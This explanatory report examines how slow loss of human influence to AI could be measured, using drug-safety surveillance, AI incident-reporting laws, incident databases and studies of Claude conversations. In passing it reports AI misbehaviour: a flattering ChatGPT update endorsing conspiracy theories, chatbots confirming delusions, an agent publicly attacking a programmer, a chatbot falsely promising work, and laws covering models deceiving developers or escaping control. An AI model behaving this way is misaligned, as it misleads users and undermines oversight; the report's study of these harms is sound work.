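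Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects suspected side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers. They replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they had arrived. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Researchers established this pattern in studies published later in 2021 and in 2022.

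Their second trial used 2019 data on 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No complaints existed, so they simulated them under three assumptions: that financially healthy applicants complained most after a refusal, that everyone complained, or that the least healthy complained most. With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638, 519 and 403 complaints respectively. The groups it flagged did suffer the harm 65% to 70% more often than average. With β raised to 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints.

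The mortgage trial also shows what happens when the assumption about reporting is wrong. When the least healthy applicants complained most, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. A faster but less cautious version of the test, with β at 1.6, flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. This was consistent with the formula, which guaranteed a relative risk of only about 0.6 (1.6/2.7).

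In both trials, the researchers had the advantage of already knowing which harm to look for. Dai and colleagues suggest that in practice, early case studies by doctors would have pointed the administrator to myocarditis. Even so, a few dozen reports were enough to identify the group at greatest risk.

### When the harm falls on everyone

The method was designed to find unequal harm and does not detect harm that is spread evenly. Suppose a million people deal with a system that harms 1% of people in every group, and one in ten of those harmed sends a report. The database receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them from a group that makes up 10% of the population. If the rate of harm later rises to 30% in every group, the database receives 30,000 reports, 3,000 of them from that group. The group's share of reports is 10% both times, so μ/μ⁰ stays at 1 and no test with β above 1 will flag the group.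 Harm common to all groups cancels out, as it does when reviewers compare agencies with their peers.

An administrator would notice a thirty-fold rise in reports, but reports could also rise because more people were using the system or because a newspaper had written about it. Dai and colleagues give a second formula for estimating a group's actual rate of harm from assumptions about how often people file true and false reports. When every group's share of reports matches its share of the population, the estimate depends entirely on those assumptions.

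The administrator could instead treat each year's users as a group and test whether recent users are over-represented among the complaints, which would turn a change over time into a difference between groups. This works only if people's readiness to report stays roughly constant from year to year, an assumption that failed badly for one painkiller.

### What doctors' reports missed about Vioxx

More than 80 million people took Vioxx (rofecoxib) between its launch in May 1999 and September 2004, when its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. One clinical trial had found 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this could mean 1.3 million additional cases worldwide.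 That figure is probably too high because it applies the trial's result even to people who took the drug only briefly, but a small fraction of it would still be a very large harm.

Hardly any of this reached the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, which pools reports from more than 100 countries. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found that the first report of a heart attack linked to Vioxx entered the database in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. The reports crossed the usual statistical warning threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market.

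The database eventually held 2,422 reports, 93% of which were filed after the withdrawal about heart attacks that had happened before it. The warning statistic reached its highest values in 2006 and 2008, years after patients had stopped taking the drug. Patadia and colleagues attribute the surge in reports to publicity and suspect that lawsuits may have contributed. Anyone who measured harm by the yearly number of reports would have concluded that Vioxx was fairly safe while on sale and became dangerous after its withdrawal.

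Doctors had understandable reasons for not reporting earlier. Heart attacks are common among older people, and the patients in Moslemzadeh and colleagues' study who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure were on average 74. Many Vioxx patients also had rheumatic diseases that raise the risk, so a doctor who saw one of them with a heart attack had several ordinary explanations for it. By contrast, even a few cases of myocarditis after vaccination looked strange, because the expected rate was no more than about two cases per million doses.

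A gradual loss of human influence would probably resemble the heart attacks more than the myocarditis, because people have always struggled to get official decisions reversed. A claimant who loses an appeal has little reason to connect the result with the automation of the welfare system, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

The heart attacks did appear in medical records, which doctors keep whether or not they suspect a drug. Patadia and colleagues searched seven databases in four European countries, covering about 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, patients taking Vioxx had an estimated 4.5 times the heart attack rate of patients not taking it. This was four years before a warning appeared in the WHO database. The method did not correct for other differences between the two groups, and the estimate later fell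 to around 2. Getting access to the records might also have taken six months to a year.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with the differences between patients more carefully, using the records of British general practitioners. In one method, they compared each patient with himself or herself, checking whether people who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure were more likely to have been on Vioxx in the preceding three months than in earlier three-month periods. This removes the effect of any fixed trait, such as sex or inherited risk. The within-patient method would have revealed the danger within two years of the launch, while a more conventional comparison between current and past users would have taken three. The researchers caution that the within-patient method exaggerates the risk while prescriptions are rising, as they were in those early years.

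Both studies still needed a contrast between taking the drug and not taking it, like the smoking studies in Rose's example. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) needed no such contrast, so it comes closest to what an investigator of gradual disempowerment would have to do. The researchers counted monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without checking which patients had taken what. Their baseline was the average for 1997 and 1998, before Vioxx and a related drug, Celebrex, went on sale. They added each month's excess over that fixed baseline to a running total, so a long series of small excesses would eventually set off an alarm.

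The first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after the launch of Vioxx. This alarm alone was weak evidence, because the researchers had set the threshold low enough to expect a false alarm about every 50 months. But a second rise began that November, and the total stayed above the threshold for 48 months, until October 2004, one month after Vioxx was withdrawn. Admissions for heart attacks were 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on sale than before and after. Admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and a type of aneurysm did not follow the same pattern, so a general change in who came to these hospitals is unlikely to explain the rise.

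The drugs alone probably do not explain it either. Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 2001. If each lasted a month, about 4.4 million people were taking one at any given time, or roughly 1.5% of the population. Older people used them more, but even if a tenth of people at risk of a heart attack were taking one of the drugs, and it doubled their risk, admissions would have risen by only 10%. Something else probably contributed, such as a change in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks, which would act like the shared error in the agencies' reports. A fixed baseline can show that a common event has become more common, but not how much each cause contributed.

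Brownstein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the strength of their evidence comes from the fall in admissions after Vioxx was withdrawn. Gradual disempowerment is hypothesized to involve changes that society might be unable to reverse, so investigators could not count on such confirmation. Experts can also misinterpret a signal. A clinical trial submitted to US regulators in June 2000 had already found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Experts at first attributed the gap to a protective effect of naproxen, and Vioxx stayed on sale for another four years.

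The Vioxx affair helped persuade regulators to search medical records routinely. Congress required a system for doing so in 2007, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its design in *The Sentinel Initiative* (2010). The agency's older databases depend on somebody recognising a side effect and reporting it. With Sentinel, FDA staff can search the records of insurers and hospitals, including for heart attacks and fractures, which people tend not to report because they are so common. Before Sentinel, the FDA could generally consult only one healthcare system at a time. The pilot version covered 100 million people by 2011, according to the Sentinel Initiative, and the full system opened in 2016. In 2024 it had 13 data partners and was still collecting new records on about 129 million people.

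Sentinel keeps data local, as an experimentalist regime does. A coordinating centre writes a program for each question and sends it to the partners. They run it on their own computers and return only summary results, which the centre checks and combines. The same arrangement could work for the 1,000 agencies. Each would keep its case files and run the centre's program to count how many decisions an official had changed, or how many appeals had reached a person. Nobody would have to notice a problem first. But the program could count only what the files contained, and the FDA has often found that insurance records lack the detail needed to answer a question.

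Running one program everywhere removes differences in how partners interpret a question, but any mistake in the program affects all of them. Suppose a common program cut the agencies' errors from 8 points to 4 but raised the correlation between them from 0.1 to 0.5. Each agency's figure would be twice as accurate, but the standard error of the yearly change in the average would rise from 3.6 points to 4.0. The FDA ran a second pilot in which federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, worked from an agreed plan but each wrote its own program, so that it could compare the two approaches. An office watching for a slow common trend could use both approaches and investigate when their results diverged.

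### When pooled reports led to action

Records cannot replace reports entirely, because a program can check only for problems its author thought of, and people who use a system every day notice problems nobody anticipated. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to such reports in several cases and concludes that combining reports seems necessary for action on a general problem, though perhaps not sufficient. Three of its four authors also worked on the statistical test for harmed groups.

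Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff at VAERS watch for unusual numbers of reports about a vaccine, and have found many side effects that way. The Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply to the customer. Academics who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns. Both systems had the data, but only VAERS had staff whose job was to look at the reports as a whole.

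Two projects by outsiders had more success. FairFare collected pay records from ride-hailing drivers, and its statistics helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. RegretsReporter, a browser extension from the Mozilla Foundation, gathered examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate number of them, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never confirmed that it had changed anything as a result. Outsiders can publish information that a company might prefer to keep private, but they cannot change its product, and many such projects close when their grants run out.

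The most instructive pair of cases involves ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot excessively flattering. Users posted examples in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. There was no formal reporting system, but likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people had the same complaint. Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines and newspapers covered it, but these accounts did not lead to a comparably quick and decisive response.

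Dai and colleagues suggest that part of the reason was how the two websites present information. Reddit threads and magazine features tell individual stories, which are easier to dismiss as exceptions than many similar complaints. Dai and colleagues also accept that the delusions were simply a harder problem, which seems the more important explanation. OpenAI could undo the flattery by restoring the previous version, but the delusions had developed gradually through long use and did not all date from one update. A handful of cases cannot settle the matter, but the quickest response followed a sudden change in one product that one company could reverse. A gradual loss of influence across many institutions would have none of those features.

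Online posts can still give early notice of a gradual change. In a separate analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, Dai and other colleagues found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted the growth almost as it happened, but could not have told from the posts what proportion of users had come to rely on ChatGPT in this way, or whether the new model was the cause. Estimating that proportion would have required data on how people used ChatGPT, which the forum did not have.

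## What do present AI reporting rules collect, and what falls outside them?

A legal duty to report could supply the usage figures that an internet forum lacks. But the AI reporting laws of the European Union, California and New York concern accidents, attacks and violations of rights. None requires anyone to report how many decisions an institution has handed to AI systems, or whether it could go back to making those decisions without them.

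### What the three laws require

The EU AI Act imposes two reporting duties, and the American laws impose one each.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for providers that it alone supervises | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
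| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | AI Office | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | State financial regulator, within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |

California's law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which limits the reporting duty to a handful of companies. High-risk systems in the EU include those that select job applicants or decide welfare claims. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 73 applies to organisations that use such systems as well as to those that make them. Article 73 is the only one of the four duties that would apply to an ordinary agency,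 bank or hospital.

EU lawmakers have postponed the rules on which Article 73 of the AI Act depends. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates, which were set in July 2026 by amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A hiring or welfare system on the market before December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits agency that installs a system in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before it has to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their makers' duties. Article 73 is in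 a different part, but it probably has little to cover until the postponed parts apply.

Both EU duties concern a "serious incident". The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

1. a death or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
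3. an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

Reports about the same model can go to different authorities. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model would generally report to the AI Office, while a company that licenses the model for a rival tool would report to a national authority. One fault in the model could therefore appear as two unrelated incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports or to publish them.

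California's threshold is much higher. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorised access to them, if it results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth is harm from a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful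 human oversight. Fifty separate incidents that each seriously injured 40 people would not count as a catastrophe, although they would harm 2,000 people in total.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It adopts some of California's key definitions but shortens the reporting deadline, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states require the same four items in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. These items describe an event but give no information about exposure, meaning the number of people, decisions or uses in which the harm could have occurred.

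California keeps the reports out of public records. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information. The summary can pool only incidents that crossed the reporting threshold.

### Ten incidents and one procedure

To find out whether rules of this kind would catch the incidents that matter, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a procedure of their own and applied it to ten documented cases. They drew its eight criteria from AI law and from older systems in public health, finance and aviation. An assessor works through these questions in order:

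1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this type of incident within the rules' scope?
3. Is it so dangerous that it needs immediate escalation, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of model weights?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, with a severity of at least 4 out of 5?
6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
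7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident for international action, issues an alert, or discards it. Five of the ten cases led to escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a flood of sexualised images from the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian operations, one to spread fake news and one to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two led to alerts: an exposed database of login credentials, and an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. Three were discarded: an alleged poison plot with no confirmed AI involvement, a case of military targeting that fell outside existing rules, and a school shooting whose perpetrator had reportedly had violent conversations with ChatGPT.

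This tested the researchers' procedure, not the laws. They then read the laws in light of the test and identified four patterns that would lead regulators to miss incidents. Ten hand-picked cases can show that a gap exists, but not how often incidents fall into it. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

Some rules require a report only after confirmed harm. In California, a developer whose model weights were stolen need not report the theft under the first category unless it results in death or injury, when there may be little left to prevent. Public health authorities, by contrast, require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Other rules set thresholds that nobody can apply in practice. Before a company can report an infringement of fundamental rights, it has to work out which legal obligations are relevant and what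 a breach would look like in its own data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude harms such as a data breach that causes documented distress to 10,000 users.

The other two patterns matter more for gradual disempowerment: assessing incidents one at a time, and treating continuing harms as if they were events.

### One incident at a time

At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, too low for escalation, while millions together would score 4 or 5. Their procedure caught this case because its fourth criterion groups incidents with a common root cause. California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for grouping. The EU AI Act mentions risks that spread "at scale across the value chain" but gives no method for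 recognising a pattern. EU financial firms already have to group technology failures that share a cause.

The evidence that grouping works is weaker than it first appears. A case needed a score of 4 to be escalated for severity, but the researchers say that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm to chatbot users reached 4 in any category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, and the procedure had no way to combine these scores. The assessors seem to have escalated both cases on their overall judgement, so a regulator with less sympathetic assessors might have discarded them.

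Grouping also works only if there are incidents to group. If the 1,000 agencies from the earlier example delegated more each year without injuring any claimant, the files would contain no small harms for an assessor to add up. There would also be no obvious root cause, since the agencies might have acted for separate and sensible reasons, such as a staff shortage in one and a case backlog in another.

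### Harm without an event

Some harms continue at a low level across a large population, with no beginning, end or single event to report. Gomez and colleagues call them standing conditions. Their main example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. They also cite a study that found signs of disempowerment in a small but growing share of Claude conversations.

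Rules written for separate events fail when harm is continuous. Psychological harm from chatbots occurs in many countries all the time, so it always meets the criteria for cross-border spread. If regulators escalate on this basis, they will do so constantly and the alerts will soon lose their meaning, but if they don't, the problem will never come up for review. Gomez and colleagues recommend tolerances, which are limits fixed in advance that trigger a review when a measured rate exceeds them. They add that nobody can set these limits until companies agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously.

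Gradual disempowerment, like a standing condition such as psychosis, would have no single event to report, but it would be even harder to detect. A person with psychosis is suffering a recognisable harm, even if its cause is difficult to trace. By contrast, someone whose welfare claim an AI system approves quickly and correctly has not been harmed and may be pleased. The hypothesised loss is a reduction in what people could still contest or reverse if they needed to.

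### Who has the data and who sees the harm

The company that runs an AI model often sees the first sign of danger but not what follows. It may detect that a user got help with a weapon, then lose track of the user. Police or doctors may later deal with the consequences without knowing that an AI model was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and consider it an argument for mandatory reporting, because developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it.

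In the school shooting case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. The procedure excluded the case because it covers harms caused by AI, and here AI was only a possible means of detecting the harm.

Developers' reports would also miss some patterns even if all developers shared their data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian operations using evidence the AI companies did not have. Similarly, an AI supplier could count the welfare cases its model handles, but only the agency knows whether it still employs officials who could handle them. None of the three laws would bring these facts together for one reader.

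### Why a count of incidents is hard to interpret

Suppose that regulators did collect every report in one place. The number of reports would still combine three quantities that Mengesha and colleagues argue analysts should separate:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

If a chatbot's users double and newspaper coverage doubles the share of harms that people report, the number of reports quadruples, even if the risk to each user stays the same. Changes in reporting similarly made the painkiller Vioxx look most dangerous after its withdrawal.

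Their remedy starts by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and the period covered. The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm for two periods, divides one by the other, and classifies the result as one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

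If the estimates are too uncertain to show a direction, the analyst labels the question "unclassifiable". Cyberattacks and deepfake scams both received this label because attackers do not disclose how often they try.

In their main case study, the researchers estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support in 2024 and 2025. No single source gave the answer, so they combined several. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published the proportions of undesirable answers from successive models, from which the researchers inferred a fall from about 60% to 8% by the end of 2025. They applied these figures to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots.

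On this estimate, relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million and those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Using rough guesses about the uncertainty, they put the probability of that label at 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

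The study therefore suggests that chatbots probably handled these conversations better in 2025, but that more people received a bad response because use grew much faster than responses improved. It does not show whether more people harmed themselves. The totals are also less certain than the direction of change. OpenAI had measured its models on particularly challenging conversations, so applying the results to all such conversations may overstate the harm. The threefold rise in exposure reflects only the growing number of users, because the researchers assumed that the same 0.15% had such conversations throughout.

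Incident databases alone would have given a very different picture. One of them, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contained one relevant individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary.

For most harms, analysts estimate exposure so they can calculate a rate. With gradual disempowerment, rising exposure may itself be the main thing to watch. Suppose AI systems go from making 20% of an agency's decisions to making 60%, while their error rate falls from 4% to 2%. Under the framework, this trajectory is "mitigating", and the lower error rate is partly good news for claimants worried about errors. But AI errors still rise from 0.8% to 1.2% of all the agency's decisions, and the tripling of AI's share would matter to the hypothesis even if the error rate had fallen to zero. The framework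 does at least make exposure explicit, unlike a count of incidents.

### What incident databases miss

Public databases are the main record of AI harms while the legal schemes are new or not yet in operation. These databases rely largely on news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter one. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. A harm with an even chance of passing each filter would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car passes most of them easily. The harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may go undetected, and the model's owner may replace it before anyone identifies the pattern.

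*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from two databases. Both define an incident as a single event, and one specifies a "sudden" event. The paper warns that harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in these databases. Their absence could distort the picture of who is affected. Most of the recorded incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as victims of deepfakes, but the missing cumulative harms may fall largely on users who come to rely on AI too much.

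Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children. Sexualised depictions were the most common individual harm, with 316 cases. The researchers caution that this reflects what gets reported, because emotional dependence develops in private and rarely produces a discrete event. They found no cases of several societal harms in their codebook, including societal destabilisation, declining quality of services and the erosion of trust in public information. Some of these harms would be unlikely to appear in incidents involving children. Still, finding no cases could mean either that a harm is absent or that it never takes a form that a newspaper would report as an incident, and the database cannot distinguish the two.

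Slow harms do sometimes produce a sudden symptom that gets reported. Li and colleagues found reports of magazines that had closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories were overwhelming the editors. The volume of such stories had presumably been growing for some time, but the closure gave journalists an event to write about. Jiao and colleagues found 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use, which also takes time to develop. An erosion of human influence might produce similar symptoms. An agency might, for example, have to suspend payments because nobody there could work without its AI system. Such symptoms would probably appear only after the agency had become dependent on the system.

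### The case for adverse-event reporting

Even so, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, makes a good case for incident reporting. Its strongest argument is that when rules cover serious damage in general, reports can reveal harms that no official had imagined. Companies can also learn about weaknesses they share with competitors and fix them before a more expensive accident. The cost to companies is limited because they report only when something has happened.

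The report recommends mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. It also favours starting with a narrow set of harms and widening the criteria as experience accumulates, because too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. This approach is close to the experimentalist method. California's data breach law is a precedent, since legislators have amended it several times to cover new kinds of information.

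Widening the criteria in this way works best for harms at the edge of the existing definition, because some of them will be reported anyway. It works less well for a change that produces no reports. Under California's law, officials will review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year. These definitions determine who has to report, but the law sets no such review for what counts as an incident. Members of the public may also submit reports, but only of critical safety incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services may choose whether to review them.

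Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that reporting works best where companies and regulators both want to prevent the harm, as they do with plane crashes. That common interest is harder to see in delegation, which earns AI companies money and saves their customers work. Their report adds that adverse-event reporting complements large-scale studies and randomised trials but does not replace them. The new laws should be judged as a complement too, because legislators did not design them to measure slow social change.

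### Could a loss of influence be a reportable event?

Present AI reporting rules could capture only fragments of a society-wide erosion of human influence, mainly in the EU. The most promising route is the EU clause on fundamental rights, because it doesn't require physical injury. If an agency's system denied claimants a human review to which EU law entitled them, the agency or its supplier might have to report this as a serious incident. But if 1,000 agencies tripled AI's share of their decisions without infringing anyone's rights, they would have nothing to report.

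The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. An official could reasonably read this to include gradual disempowerment if the effects came from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The makers of those models must assess systemic risks, but Article 55 requires them to report only serious incidents. The code of practice that implements these duties names four areas of high risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. None of them clearly includes institutions willingly handing over decisions. A developer's assessment of its own model also could not show the combined effect of every model in use.

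An investigator might learn more from the EU's public register of AI systems than from EU incident reports, since the register could show which systems are available for a given purpose. But it does not show how many decisions each system makes. The final text of the 2026 amendments also simplified the entries for systems in sensitive fields that their makers consider low-risk (Council of the European Union, 2026).

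Gradual disempowerment can fall outside the incident reporting rules in California and New York because it requires no theft of model weights, deception or escape from control. Even if people eventually became poorer or died sooner as a result, the harm would not come from a single incident. California's yearly summary could therefore accurately show no critical safety incidents throughout such a decline.

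## What do data on AI use and work show, locally and in aggregate?

Data on AI use and work show people handing more tasks to AI systems and mostly liking the results, while some employers hire fewer beginners. The data come from conversation logs, interviews and employment figures, which, unlike incident reports, don't depend on anything going wrong. They reveal some changes that no single user or employer could have seen, but none of them measures a loss of human influence directly. Much of the evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a commercial interest in how its products appear.

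### Conversations that could mislead users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that they believe false things about the world, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

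In the researchers' example, a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to rank economic needs above nature, which she would not have done on her own. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

This definition covers much less than the loss of human influence. It excludes the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, unless people need the skill to understand the world or act on their values. It also excludes cases where people live in a world they dislike and cannot change. A citizen who knows that AI systems make every official decision and clearly states her objection is not situationally disempowered, although she would be a central case for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

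The researchers could seldom tell a user's values from the logs, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case might be an assistant confirming a delusion about a government plot, or a user handing over decisions in many areas of life. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. This test is lenient, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

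Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If people held 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

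Signs that a user had actually been misled were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had acted on it by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed later regret. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so they could not have reported the harm.

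### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic normally keeps conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Users talked more about high-risk subjects as the year went on, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp rise, but the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping on the release date. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

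Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 600 are complaints about basic failures and 20 are potentially disempowering. If a new model halves the failures, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 20 now make up 2.9% of the total instead of 2%. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

Anthropic could detect this trend, but no user could have noticed it from their own conversations alone. To a regulator, though, Anthropic is itself a single local unit, and it could not tell whether the same thing was happening at other AI companies. A rise at one company may not mean a rise across society, since it could be offset by a fall at another or reflect vulnerable users moving between them. The researchers published their prompts and rating scales so that others could run the same analysis, much as the FDA's partners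 run a common program on their own medical records.

### Why satisfied users are poor evidence

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this held for all three forms. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when people had acted or made judgements against their own values, and these people often expressed regret. So low ratings can reveal harms that users recognise, but ratings tend to be higher than average when users don't recognise the harm. An agency that judged its AI assistant by user satisfaction might see the assistant's score improve as it misled more people.

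The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People may also like being told what to do and be no worse off for it.

Developers train assistants partly on such preferences, so a bias in the ratings could become a bias in the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced up to 32 answers to each, and a preference model picked the one it predicted people would favour most. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering answers among those picked. This suggests that selecting for what people prefer would neither make the problem much worse nor correct it.

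Interviews with frequent users suggest something similar. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews, and visits at home and at work. Participants most often reported a stronger ability to shape their own lives. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much overall.

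Fewer participants felt better able to deal with institutions, although one parent in Singapore could now question the clinicians treating their son. Participants who felt more capable themselves rarely felt they had any power over what AI would do to society. A German actor said of AI's effects, "I can't stop it."

Relative disempowerment might feel like this combination, with people able to do more for themselves but having no more say over events. But the finding is weak evidence that this is happening. The sample was small and consisted of daily users, who presumably found chatbots useful, and several of the researchers worked at Google. People can also feel powerless over a technology that they still control through elections and laws.

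### How much autonomy people give agents

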